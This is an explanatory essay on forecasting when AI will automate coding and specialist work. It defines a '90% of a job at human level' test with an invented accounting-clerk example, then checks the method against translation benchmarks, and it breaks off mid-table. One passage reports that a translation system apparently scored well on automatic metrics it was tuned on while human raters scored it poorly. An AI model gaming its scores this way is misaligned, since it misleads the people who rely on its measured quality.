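# Forecasting when AI will automate coding and specialist professional work, and the test of doing 90% of a job at human level

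## What is being forecast, and why coding and rare skills get different dates

Forecasts of AI automation estimate when AI will do work that people are now paid to do. Investors, AI executives and researchers make many of these forecasts. A common one is that AI will take over routine translation and software coding within one or two years, and professionals' rarer skills within five to ten. Forecasters also tend to consider AI useful in a job once it outperforms most people on most of the work, even if it never manages the rest. A rule of thumb for this is the 90% test, which AI passes when it does about 90% of a job at least as well as most people who do that job.

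This combination of forecasts is common and has no single source. The closest is *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview in which the podcaster Patel questioned Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei expected AI to do end-to-end coding in one or two years. He gave a 90% chance that AI would become what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His remaining doubts were about wars, corporate turmoil, and tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

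Other predictions about AI and work do not all concern the same event. Amjad Masad, who runs the coding company Replit, holds that "functional AGI" is enough to transform the economy, according to Business News Orange County's *The economy doesn't need true AGI, says Replit CEO* (2025). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, though METR's *AGI* lists several rival definitions.) The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital's *2026* treats coding agents, programs that write and run code on their own, as the first example of AGI, with more to follow. In *Amjad Masad & Adam D'Angelo*, an episode of the investor podcast The a16z Show, D'Angelo puts the automation of remote work about five years off. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects to wait about a decade for an agent one would hire like an employee or an intern, according to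 Willison (2025) in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*.

### One job, taken apart

*Beyond Job Displacement*, by the economists Autor and Thompson (2026), starts from accounting clerks, an occupation that seemed destined for obsolescence when computers arrived forty years ago. A clerk at a small wholesaler, for example, enters invoices, matches payments to them, reconciles the books with the bank statement, chases late payers and answers the auditor's questions. Each of these is a task, one piece of work with a recognisable result. The job is all the tasks that the wholesaler pays the clerk to do. Most of this work is routine, meaning that it recurs in much the same form at this firm and thousands of others, and any textbook explains it.

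A few times a year, the clerk faces something unusual, such as a supplier going bankrupt while holding a deposit, or an old customer disputing a bill because the founder once agreed a discount over the phone. Handling these cases well takes long-tail skills, which are the many professional skills that come up rarely, that few documents describe, or that apply only in one firm or field. They are called long-tail because the rare skills form a long, thin tail on a chart of how often each skill comes up. Each one matters little to the clerk's year, but together they may be a good part of the reason the firm employs a clerk and doesn't just buy software.

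Tasks also differ in how easily anyone can tell good work from bad. Reconciling an account is a verifiable task, meaning that someone can check the result quickly and with little effort, because the two balances either match or they don't. If the clerk gives a late payer another sixty days, the firm has to wait sixty days to find out whether that was the right decision. Even then it may never know, since it can't see how much a stricter approach would have brought in. Rare tasks are often hard to check, but some are easy, such as converting an invoice from an unusual currency.

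A forecast also depends on whether it compares AI with an average worker, a skilled professional or the best expert. 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful* reports that the best models complete short, real-world coding tasks better than most human experts. That is a high standard on a narrow range of work. The 90% test compares AI with most people who do the job, which is a lower standard, but it covers a much wider range of work, so an AI system could meet either standard while failing the other.

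A median forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. It can be years earlier than the date by which the same person feels sure. Patel, who employs video editors, says they take months to learn his taste and his audience's. He asked Amodei when he would have no preference between an editor who had worked with him for six months and an AI that had done the same. Amodei's hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", was one to two years, maybe one to three. He called it a very safe bet, at 95% or 99%, that such AI would exist within ten years. His median therefore falls between early 2027 and early 2029, and he is nearly sure of it by 2036.

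An editor's slowly acquired feel for one client is a very good example of a long-tail skill, and Amodei's median for it is close to his date for coding. His ten years allows for the chance that he is wrong, and is not a prediction that rare skills will arrive in the 2030s. So even his forecast, the closest match to the common claim, differs from it on rare skills. Someone who says "five to ten years" for professional skills may mean a median, a range around a median, or a date by which they are nearly certain, and the reader has to find out which.

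### Doing the work, taking it over, and costing people their jobs

Suppose an AI system can do nine-tenths of the clerk's work as well as most clerks. The wholesaler may still not use it, because nobody has connected it to the bank or because the auditor objects. If the firm does use it, the clerk may stay on and spend the freed hours recovering debts that the firm used to write off. So a forecast can be about when AI can do the work, when AI does most of the work, or when people lose the jobs. Each of these events has its own date, and the last may never happen.

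Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, likewise separates the argument of those who fear mass unemployment into three premises. AI must become able to do the vast majority of tasks in most white-collar professions within about a decade, employers must adopt it quickly and lay people off, and new jobs must fall short of replacing the old ones. Someone can accept the first premise and reject either of the others. The camp that Tawil calls "the patient" disputes the date in the first premise, expecting more than ten years to pass before AI reliably completes many work tasks.

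Much of the confusion in coding forecasts comes from treating these events as the same, and Amodei complained to Patel about this. In 2025 he had predicted that models would write 90% of the lines of code within three to six months. He says this happened at Anthropic and among many users of its models, but that people took him to mean companies would need 90% fewer engineers. In his sequence, models go from writing 90% of the lines to writing all of them, then to doing 90% of end-to-end software engineering tasks, including setting up computing environments, testing features and writing memos, and then to doing all of today's tasks. He does expect demand for engineers to fall by 90%, but only after these stages. Patel objected to the lines-of-code milestone because compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, already write all the lines in one sense, and nobody measures productivity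 that way.

In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan divides software work into deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering something the engineer can answer for. He puts execution, meaning coding and debugging, at perhaps a third of the work before AI. On that figure, an AI that did 90% of the coding and debugging and nothing else would do 30% of the job, far short of the 90% test. Narayanan has not seen the other two parts shrink so far. Amodei's higher rungs include some of that work, so the two men disagree about how much of the job AI will do, and counting lines of AI-written code cannot settle that disagreement.

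The adoption lag is the time between AI being able to do a kind of work and AI doing most of that work. It can be as long as the forecast time until AI has the ability. Amodei, who gave one to two years for the technology, told Patel that the trillions in revenue might take another one or two years, or at a stretch five, though he was sceptical of five. Fortune (2026) reported this uncertainty as his reason for spending less aggressively on computing capacity than some rivals. Adding the figures gives two to seven years for widespread paid use, which overlaps with the five to ten that people quote for rare skills. Narayanan thinks the last stage, in which organisations rebuild themselves around the technology, takes decades. He cites the electrification of factories, where owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric one and gained little. It took forty years to develop a factory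 layout that made good use of electric power.

Translation is the most advanced case, and the events being forecast have not happened together there. Narayanan says that AI was close to human parity nearly a decade ago, yet the employment of human translators has stayed roughly stable. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports falls of 20–50% in demand on online freelance platforms for skills that AI easily replaces, such as writing and translation. Both findings can hold, because the first is about the number of people in the occupation and the second is about the amount of work on offer in one part of the market. A forecast that "AI will take over translation" could be true or false depending on which measure its author meant.

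According to the same review, most measures of a job's "exposure" to AI record only whether automating its tasks is feasible, and leave out the economic, legal and social conditions that determine how fast AI is adopted. Surveys have a related problem. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* points out that AI experts gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do all tasks better than a human by 2032, but dated the automation of all jobs much later. The commenter suspects the experts answered carelessly, though some of them may have read one question as being about ability and the other as being about replacement.

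The 90% test measures only AI capability. In a remark collected in *SWE/CS career guide*, Tamay Besiroglu describes how employment could stay very high even after AI passes the test. Everyone would move to the remaining 10% of tasks, which would become more valuable because they are needed to make use of what AI produces. It is unclear whether there would be enough demand for that work to keep employment so high, and the answer may differ between clerks and engineers.

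### Why coding comes first

The case for two horizons starts with how developers train AI models. In pre-training, a model learns to predict enormous quantities of text and picks up whatever skills the text contains. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks, receives scores, and is trained to strengthen whatever led to high scores. Pre-training works best for skills with many examples, while reinforcement learning works best for tasks that can be scored quickly, cheaply and accurately, because a training run needs many attempts. Amodei says that performance on mathematics contests rises with the logarithm of training time, so each doubling of training time adds about the same amount. He says Anthropic sees similar scaling on a wide variety of other tasks.

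Code suits both phases because there is a great deal of it on the internet and a computer can test a program in moments with no person involved. In *AI Came for the Coders. Understanding Why Tells Us Who's Next*, the software engineer and poet Robert Peake (2026) uses this to explain the order in which work is automated. *AI came for work that is easy to grade* (Neely, 2026) summarises his view as being that exposure depends on whether a machine can check the output and whether people agree on what good looks like. Code does well on both. A machine can check a poem's form, but it can't settle whether the poem is any good.

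Translation only partly fits the usual claim. It has abundant examples, because many texts exist in two languages, but it has nothing like a test suite. A bilingual reader has to judge the result, and two good translators will differ. The early date for translation rests mainly on the abundant examples and on limiting the forecast to "routine" work, which excludes poems and contracts where one wrong word costs money.

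Checking matters after training as well, when a firm decides what to hand over. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this with two inequalities. Automation of a task $i$ pays when

$$c_A(i) < w,$$

where $c_A(i)$ is the cost of having an AI agent do the task, with the measurement that this requires, and $w$ is the wage of the person who would otherwise do it. Checking the result is affordable when

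$$c_H(i) < B,$$

where $c_H(i)$ is what it costs a human expert to establish, soon enough to be useful, whether the output is right, and $B$ is the most anyone will pay to know. Reconciling the wholesaler's bank account satisfies both. The decision about the late payer may satisfy only the inequality for automation: an agent produces an answer for pennies, and nobody can say at a reasonable price whether it was a good one. A cautious firm might keep the clerk on that task even if the agent were in fact the better judge.

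Long-tail skills have the opposite profile to code. Examples are few because the situations are rare, feedback arrives late and depends partly on luck, and much of the knowledge, such as what the founder said on the phone about the discount, was never written down. Patel said that in his own work, language models do "a seven-out-of-ten job" of picking the best clips from a transcript, but he has no lasting way to teach them to do better, as he could with an employee. He suspects that coding moved fast partly because the codebase is a written record of the project, which few other jobs have. Amodei accepted this description but drew a more hopeful lesson from it. If a model can read in minutes what takes a new engineer six months to absorb, then some of what we call learning on the job is reading, and other jobs could write more down.

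The largest disagreement is over whether skill at work that developers can score transfers to work they can't. Amodei says he already sees substantial transfer, and that the purpose of training on particular tasks is to produce general ability, as training on a wide range of internet text did for language. Patel replied that if models generalised so well, there would be little reason to emphasise verification. He added that weak transfer would hold back software engineering too, since an engineer's job includes work that no test can grade. In July 2026 Narayanan still judged AI to be much better at verifiable tasks than at others. Controlled studies don't settle the question, because over 70% of the experiments that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks.

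A five-to-ten-year date for rare skills therefore assumes moderate transfer. If transfer is strong, those skills should follow coding closely, which is Amodei's hunch about the video editor. If it is weak, ten years may be too short. Neely places legal drafting, financial models and compliance checks closer to coding than most people in those professions would like, so parts of a lawyer's or an accountant's job may be automated by the early date and the rest later.

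### The steps of a forecast

A forecaster should first define the test by specifying the job, the comparator, the share of the work, which of the three events is being forecast, and the observable fact that will settle whether the forecast came true (the resolution criterion). The forecaster should then measure how much of the work AI does to that standard today and project the trend to a median date with a range around it. If the forecast concerns use or employment, the forecaster should add the adoption lag. Finally, the forecaster should score past predictions made by the same people and with the same methods against what happened, and adjust the date.

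## What counts as doing 90% of a job at human level

Each of these forecasts has to start by defining the test. The phrase "90% of a job at human level" doesn't specify what the 90% is a share of, which people AI has to match, how often it may fail, how much it may cost, or how much human help it may have. Two careful people can answer these questions differently and so disagree about whether the same AI has passed the test for the same job.

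The test has a close precedent. In a 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than "the median human paid to do that task". The 90% test applies to one job at a time rather than the whole economy, so AI could pass it for accounting clerks years before it passes for lawyers. The survey question specified which humans to compare machines with, but respondents still had to guess what made up 90% of all tasks.

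### Ninety per cent of what

The table shows invented figures for a year's work by the clerk at the small wholesaler. Suppose an AI system does the first three kinds of work as well as most clerks do, and the other three worse. The value column gives the price an outside firm would charge for each kind of work.

| Kind of work | Pieces a year | Hours | Value | AI matches most clerks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
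| Entering invoices | 6,000 | 600 | $15,000 | Yes |
| Matching payments to invoices | 3,200 | 320 | $10,000 | Yes |
| Reconciling bank accounts | 250 | 200 | $10,000 | Yes |
| Chasing late payers | 480 | 320 | $30,000 | No |
| Answering the auditor | 50 | 80 | $10,000 | No |
| Disputes and bankruptcies | 20 | 80 | $25,000 | No |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 1,600 | $100,000 | |
| **AI's share** | 94.5% | 70% | 35% | |

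The AI comfortably passes the 90% test if we count pieces of work, but it fails if we count hours and falls far short if we count value. If we count kinds of work, it does three out of six. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), which surveyed people at AI conferences in 2018, used roughly this last method. It defined human tasks as all the unique tasks that people are paid to do, so entering an invoice would count once, however many invoices arrive.

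Each measure can change even when the AI's abilities do not. The AI's share by number of pieces depends on how finely someone divides the work. If we split every invoice into reading it and typing it in, that share rises to almost 97%. The AI's share by value depends on prices, which respond to AI. If AI makes the first three kinds of work 80% cheaper to buy, its share by value drops from 35% to under 10%.

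Hours are the best of the four measures for most purposes. Firms can log them, splitting a task into smaller ones doesn't increase the total, and they determine how much labour AI could save. But hours understate the importance of the disputes, which take 5% of the clerk's time but account for a quarter of the value. A forecaster can address this by basing the test on the hours firms recorded before AI arrived and also reporting the share of the work AI can do by value.

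Leaving work out of the total can also raise the percentage. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to rate AI's answers on more than 6,000 kinds of task from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what each occupation involves. They included only tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model would save at least 10% of the time. Across all the models they tested, 60% of the answers were usable without edits, but that figure covers only work that suits a language model. If such work made up 70% of a job, and no answers on the rest were usable, the figure for the whole job would be 42%.

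### Better than whom

Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* points out that there is no single human level, because people differ so much at any kind of mental work. The choice of standard can cut a score by more than half. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, workers rated each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. The same answers scored 60% when the standard was a 7 (met the minimum requirements as delivered), 49.7% when it was an 8 (as good as an average worker's) and 27% when it was a 9 (better than an average worker's).

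Those figures pool 41 models, many of them now old, so the gaps between the standards are more informative than the levels. The gaps may also narrow. Mertens and colleagues extend recent progress to 2030 and get success rates of 88–97% at the minimum standard and 78–91% for work better than the average worker's. They regard this as an upper bound. If progress is close to that fast, a stricter standard delays the date by a few years at most.

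Some researchers compare AI with the general public. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult, and scores AI from 0% to 100% against that person's range of mental abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, given the same instructions and tools as the AI. These are reasonable baselines for general ability but poor ones for a job. Most adults can't program, so programming better than most of them is little evidence that an AI can do a programmer's job. For this reason, Ngo argues in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) for comparing AI with experts. Todd makes a similar point in *Do we already have AGI?*, noting that employers hire specialists rather than people picked at random.

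"Most people who do that job" therefore means, roughly, the median clerk or the median translator. *Position*, a framework from Google DeepMind (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), calls this level "Competent" and defines it as at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the skill. Its next level, "Expert", starts at the 90th percentile. That number is unrelated to 90% of a job, since an AI could outperform nine in ten clerks at entering invoices and be useless at the rest of the job.

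"Human level" also depends on which tools the human may use. A reader of Todd's essay objected that a mathematician with software is far more capable than the same mathematician with a pencil. Morris and colleagues suggest using realistic conditions, such as comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the driver the car would replace. By the same reasoning, the clerk gets her accounting software and the translator gets his file of past translations. Whether they also get AI depends on the purpose of the comparison. A firm deciding whether to keep the clerk should compare AI alone with the clerk using AI. Someone tracking AI's ability over several years needs a fixed target, so they should leave AI out of the human's tools.

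Workers also rely on what they have learned on the job. In the discussion under Ngo's post, one commenter described spending a month or two designing an unusual lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, until he could tell at once how any change would affect its performance. Each answer was a one-second task, but it depended on weeks of learning that no text on the internet could replace. Ngo replied that the month of research was the real task, and that testing AI on the resulting answers would be unfair. The commenter's point seems more important for the 90% test, because the wholesaler pays for a clerk who already knows its customers. The study should therefore use clerks who do, and give the AI the firm's records.

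### How reliable, how cheap and how closely watched

Human workers are less reliable than people tend to imagine. In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks in office software, human annotators scored zero on 29% of the tasks and above 50 on only 21%. AI agents did worse. No agent scored zero on fewer than 38% of the tasks or above 50 on more than 14%. People might do better in their own jobs than on a benchmark, but requiring perfection from AI would still hold it to a higher standard than human workers meet.

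Average performance can hide serious errors. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" because its pictures were better than most people can draw, even though it sometimes drew hands with the wrong number of fingers. That mistake does little harm. But an AI that enters 999 invoices more neatly than any clerk and then pays the thousandth to a fraudster might have a higher average score than the clerk and still be unsuitable for the job. The test should therefore count serious errors separately.

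Some definitions include cost. The survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked when machines could do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Including cost brings the test closer to an employer's decision, but it also makes the result depend on wages. The same AI might pass in Zurich, where wages are higher, and fail in Manila.

Supervision is harder to deal with because it can turn a failure into a pass. Mertens and colleagues counted answers scoring 4 to 6 on their scale, which were useful after a person had edited them, as help for the worker rather than automation. Morris and colleagues separate autonomy from ability, with six levels of autonomy from no AI to an AI that works alone. A hospital, for example, might use a system only as a consultant even though it could work alone. Firms also supervise their human staff, so a fair rule is to allow the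 AI as much supervision as a clerk normally gets and subtract any additional human time from the hours the AI saves.

### Other thresholds

The best-known rival definition is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It has the strengths of focusing on paid work and requiring autonomy, which rules out an assistant that needs constant correction. But "most" could mean 51% or 95%, and the definition doesn't specify which humans the systems must outperform. Morris and colleagues add that some important abilities have no clear market value, and that a definition based on economic value may seem to require that firms use the system, which they might not do for legal or social reasons.

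The vagueness has already caused a dispute. The writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, editor of the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, applied the same one-sentence definition and disagreed, and in early 2026 she called for clearer milestones. OpenAI itself gives AGI less prominence in its 2026 principles than it did in its charter, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

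DeepMind's levels are much clearer about which people to compare AI with, but they leave open what share of the work it must do. Morris and colleagues considered requiring AI to pass at least 90% of a set of tasks, but hesitated to fix any figure. They expected the right share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people are also inconsistent across tasks. The 90% threshold is therefore a convention, and 85% or 95% would be as easy to defend.

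Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of paid tasks at or above the level of a typical human. A 99% threshold includes most of the long tail of tasks, which the 90% test can leave out. The median respondent in 2018 expected AI to reach 50% of tasks in 10 years, 90% in 25 and 99% in 50, so going from 90% to 99% would take as long as reaching 90%.

Those dates are old, but they help show how people respond to thresholds. The respondents saw the three percentages together and gave widely spaced dates for them. The researchers Zhang and colleagues surveyed in 2019 saw only the 90% version, and their median date was 2060. In 2016, a similar group was asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and their median was 2058. The groups and years differed, but one would still expect a much easier threshold to give a much earlier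 date. Perhaps people who see a single threshold hardly notice how strict it is. If so, forecasters should ask for dates at two or three thresholds at once.

Forecasters give much later dates when asked about whole jobs instead of tasks. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every possible task, and 2116 for all occupations becoming fully automatable.

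Executives' definitions tend to change from one account to the next. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, speaks of "professional-grade AGI", which Deseret News (2026) explains as AI able to do almost everything a human professional does. Fortune (2026) quotes him as predicting "human-level performance on most, if not all professional tasks" within 18 months. He rightly compares AI with a working professional, but "most" and "almost everything" are far apart. In the clerk's year, "most" could leave out 600 hours of work and "almost everything" could leave out 80.

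The two founders of Poolside, a company that builds AI models for programming, use different standards. Its chief executive, Jason Warner, told a Fortune conference that AGI is when AI can "basically do the equivalent information work for a person", but added that this doesn't mean replacing the person (Pringle, 2025, *Every young worker can have an 'infinitely patient, senior' leader sitting beside*). His co-founder Eiso Kant, in an interview with the World Economic Forum, described AI that is as capable as the best software developer, the best lawyer and the best accountant. Warner's standard is close to the 90% test, though it doesn't include a number, while Kant's is far stricter. An investor who heard both men might mistakenly think they were giving dates for the same event.

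Sequoia Capital avoids the measurement problem by defining AGI as "the ability to figure things out". It offers as one possible check whether you can hire an agent for the work, which is close to the question a buyer asks. The definition doesn't specify a failure rate, so a good anecdote can satisfy it. The firm's main example is an agent that spends 31 minutes looking for someone to manage relations with software developers, and returns one candidate and a draft email. The example is impressive, but nobody knows whether the candidate would take the job or, without a comparison, whether an ordinary recruiter would have found someone better.

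Some thresholds measure the effects of AI's ability rather than the ability itself. METR lists two, $100 billion in profits and 10% annual growth in the world economy. Both are easy to check, at least in principle. But they depend on sales as well as ability, and a company could earn $100 billion from AI that does only a fifth of each person's job. The AI Futures Project's Automated Coder milestone is more direct, since it depends on whether a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than its coding AI, but outsiders can't observe that preference.

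### The case for most people and most of the job

The argument for the 90% test starts with the workers employers can hire. A wholesaler can't hire the best accounting clerk in the country. It chooses from the people who apply, and half of all clerks are below the median. If AI matches most clerks, it is already competitive with the person the wholesaler would otherwise hire, and whether it also matches the best expert matters little to the wholesaler's choice.

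The other half of the argument is that an AI can be valuable before it can do the whole job. The AI in the table fails the test when the work is measured in hours, yet it could free the clerk from 1,120 of her 1,600 hours even if it never settled a dispute. A forecaster who waited for AI to reach 99% would record no event during the years in which most of the clerk's working day changed. Morris and colleagues accept much of this when they say that broad but imperfect ability can have a large impact.

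A good objection is that ordinary workers' failings are easier for employers to handle. A clerk who doesn't know how to deal with a bankrupt supplier usually notices that she doesn't know and asks the founder. Morris and colleagues treat knowing when to ask for help as a prerequisite for general ability, and AI agents don't always know when to ask. Even Sequoia Capital, which thinks AGI has arrived, says that agents "sometimes charge confidently down exactly the wrong path". An AI system used by a thousand firms may also make the same mistake at all of them, whereas clerks' mistakes would vary from firm to firm.

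An AI could be described as doing 90% of a job at human level if it does 90% of the work and hands over the rest, or if it attempts all of the work and gets a tenth of it wrong without warning. The difference matters a great deal in practice, because in the second case somebody has to check everything.

### What the remaining tenth costs

Suppose AI takes over a share $s$ of a job's hours, and people spend a fraction $c$ of the time saved on checking its work. The output of each worker rises by the factor

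$$G = \frac{1}{(1-s) + cs}.$$

If AI replaces 90% of the human hours and its work needs no checking, each unit of output takes a tenth as much human time as before, so $G$ is 10. It can't go higher, however fast or cheap the AI becomes. The same limit appears in computing as Amdahl's law, which describes how much a program speeds up when only part of it runs faster. If checking takes a fifth of the time saved, $G$ falls to $1/(0.1 + 0.18)$, or about 3.6. For the AI in the table, which replaces 70% of the hours, $G$ is 3.3 without checking and 2.3 with it.

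The formula can also be used to compare improvements. If checking takes a fifth of the time saved, raising the AI's share of the work from 90% to 99% increases the gain from 3.6 to 4.8. Keeping the share at 90% and halving the checking increases the gain to 5.3. At this point, making the AI's existing work more trustworthy helps more than extending it to nearly all of the remaining work. This supports the test's allowance for the AI to leave a tenth of the job undone, and it counts against any version of the test that ignores supervision.

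Even the ceiling of 10 assumes the remaining work stays the same size, and it may grow. If a clerk who no longer sees the routine invoices loses her sense of what is normal, she could take twice as long over each dispute, and the ceiling would fall to 5. The wholesaler also needs ten times as much business before one clerk can produce ten times as much. Otherwise it gets the same output from fewer hours.

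Reliability brings a different calculation. Suppose a piece of work has ten steps, each depending on the one before, and AI gets each step right 90% of the time. The chance that it gets through all ten is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

If a task has ten steps that must all be right, and errors are independent, an AI that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete about a third of such tasks correctly. To complete 90% of them, it would need to get each step right about 99% of the time.

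The value of the AI also depends on how its failures are spread. If it always succeeds at nine of the ten steps and always fails at the same one, it never finishes the work alone, but a person knows exactly where to step in, and the firm can get close to the full tenfold gain. If the failures are scattered at random, the AI finishes the work alone about 35% of the time, but nobody knows which results to trust.

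Errors don't have to be final, because the AI can notice a mistake and try again. Suppose a check catches 80% of the failed steps and the AI gets one more attempt at each. A step now succeeds with probability $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.972$, and all ten succeed 75% of the time. If the check catches every failure, all ten succeed 90% of the time. Retrying works well for software, where tests catch many mistakes within seconds, and for the clerk's bank reconciliation. It works less well when no quick check exists, as with giving a late payer sixty more days. It also doesn't help if the AI gets the second attempt wrong for the same reason as the first, or if the mistake was an email that the customer has already read.

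The evidence on long tasks is mixed. Mertens and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in task length lowered the success rate by about 6.6 percentage points from 60%, and they could detect no decline in roughly half of the occupational groups. If a ten-hour task were ten one-hour tasks in a row, all of which had to succeed, the success rate would have fallen from 60% to 0.6%. The models may recover from many of their errors, or one failed step may not ruin the result in much of this work. The raters may also have missed faults in long answers.

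In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, by contrast, scores fell as tasks got longer, and fell more sharply for AI than for people. The two studies tested different kinds of work. In the first, models wrote a text response and a worker judged it. In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, agents had to produce finished documents in office software and keep track of their progress. The 35% figure seems a reasonable caution about producing finished documents this way, but far too pessimistic about writing text responses.

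### A criterion that two strangers would apply alike

Mantic reproduces a prediction-market question about AGI that was written to avoid resolving as "yes" on a technicality. It relies on the idea of a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that a firm could hire for almost any remote job. This conveys the question's intent, but the judge must still decide what counts as dropping in, and two judges could disagree, as Ball and Cotra did.

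A usable criterion has to make those decisions beforehand. For the clerk's job, it could say that the forecast comes true if, by 31 December 2028, an independent study finds that one AI system on general sale meets all of these conditions:

1. **Work.** The study covers everything that accounting clerks did in a full year, including the audit, at 30 randomly chosen small wholesalers. It counts the work in hours, as the clerks logged them before their firms adopted AI.
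2. **Comparator.** Clerks with at least a year at their firm do a random sample of each kind of work, using their normal software and records but no AI. The AI system does the same sample with the same records.
3. **Quality.** Two experienced bookkeepers grade the results without knowing who produced them, and a third decides where they disagree. The AI passes a kind of work if its average grade equals or beats that of more than half the clerks, and if it makes errors costing over $1,000 no more often than the median clerk.
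4. **Share.** The kinds of work that the AI passes make up at least 90% of the hours, after the study subtracts any time people spent instructing, checking and correcting the AI beyond the supervision that clerks normally get.
5. **Cost.** The AI, together with that extra human time, costs no more than the clerks' pay for the same work.

If nobody publishes such a study by the end of 2029, the forecast is void.

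Some of these numbers are arbitrary. Another author might prefer fifty firms or a $5,000 error, but people can apply the figures consistently without agreeing with them. The last rule prevents either side from claiming to have won because nobody did the study, but it also means that forecasters should find out whether anyone plans to do it or pay for it. For a translator or a software developer, the author would change only the graders and the definition of a serious error.

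In the invented clerk's job, AI can already do tasks that make up 70% of the hours. Chasing late payers takes another 20%, so learning to do that as well as most clerks would bring the AI to exactly 90%, before the study subtracts any extra checking. Answering the auditor and settling the disputes take 5% each, so learning both would bring it only to 80%, even if it did its existing tasks perfectly. The date when AI meets the criterion for this job therefore depends on when it can judge which customers deserve more time, and on whether two bookkeepers can agree that it judged well.

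## Checking the method on translation, where forecasts have come due

Translation is a good test of the method because AI researchers forecast a date for it in 2016, and that date has passed. The survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al.) covered 32 narrow milestones as well as machines doing every task. Forty-two machine-learning researchers answered the main translation question.

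The question described an AI that translates as well as an untrained person who speaks both languages fluently. The AI had to do this "for most types of text, and for most popular languages", including difficult ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic. The median answer was eight years, or 2024.

That is a low standard. Someone who grew up speaking Polish at home and English at school meets it, but no agency would hire her to translate a contract. Grace and colleagues nevertheless wrote in their abstract that researchers expected AI to outperform humans at translating languages by 2024, and under their main chart they described the milestones as matching or surpassing "human expert/professional performance". Anyone who read only those parts would think the 42 respondents had made a bolder forecast than they did.

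The survey also had two questions about learning a language from very little material. Respondents gave a median of ten years for AI to translate speech in a new language after seeing only subtitled films, and almost 17 years for it to match a team of experts at translating a newly discovered language from a single bilingual document. So even in 2016, researchers expected languages with few examples to take longer.

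### How to tell whether a translation is good

Scoring the forecast requires a measure of translation quality, and the most careful one is error marking. WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, has run a yearly competition between translation systems since 2006. An annotator who knows both languages compares a passage with its translation, highlights each error, labels it minor or major, and then scores the passage from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first should make the score more reliable than a general impression. For some languages, professional translators also classify each error, for example as a mistranslation or a grammatical error, and a formula converts the errors into penalties, so a perfect translation scores zero.

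Annotators often disagree about how good a translation is. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, had several annotators score the same texts and measured the correlation between their scores, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.28 for Japanese and 0.23 for Chinese.

Another method is blind preference, in which raters choose the better of two translations without knowing which is human. This makes small differences easier to notice, but it doesn't show whether either translation is good enough to use. WMT (2026) now combines the two methods by having annotators mark errors in several translations of the same passage side by side, as *Contrastive ESA* (2026) proposes.

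Automatic scores are much cheaper than human ratings, but developers can train their systems to do well on them. In 2025, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair but did considerably worse with human annotators. Kocmi and colleagues suspect this was because its developers had used similar metrics in training. For Egyptian Arabic, it ranked first on automatic scores, but human annotators gave it 3.2 out of 100.

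How much of the text raters see can also change the result. In March 2018, Microsoft announced that its system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. Its raters had scored sentences one at a time, and their scores for the system and for professional translators showed no statistically significant difference. Later that year, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk repeated the comparison with professional translators as raters, showing them either single sentences or whole articles. The raters preferred the human translation more strongly when they read whole articles.

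The reason is that some errors are invisible in a single sentence. A system might translate a company's name one way in the first paragraph and another way in the third, and each sentence would look fine on its own. Some of the test's Chinese articles were also translations from English, which tend to be simpler than original writing. WMT has since dealt with both problems. Kocmi and colleagues used only texts originally written in the source language, and gave systems and annotators passages in the context of their documents.

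Microsoft's claim was also much narrower than the 2016 milestone, since it covered one kind of text and one language pair in one direction.

### AI against professional translators

In the 2025 competition, annotators judged AI systems on 16 language pairs, and professional translators supplied a human translation for 15 of them. Kocmi and colleagues deliberately chose difficult news articles, social media posts and speech. The table gives the results for the 13 pairs that have both a human translation and a score out of 100.

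| Languages | Professional translator | Best AI system | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | +12.9 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | +7.9 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | +6.3 |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | +5.5 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | +4.2 |
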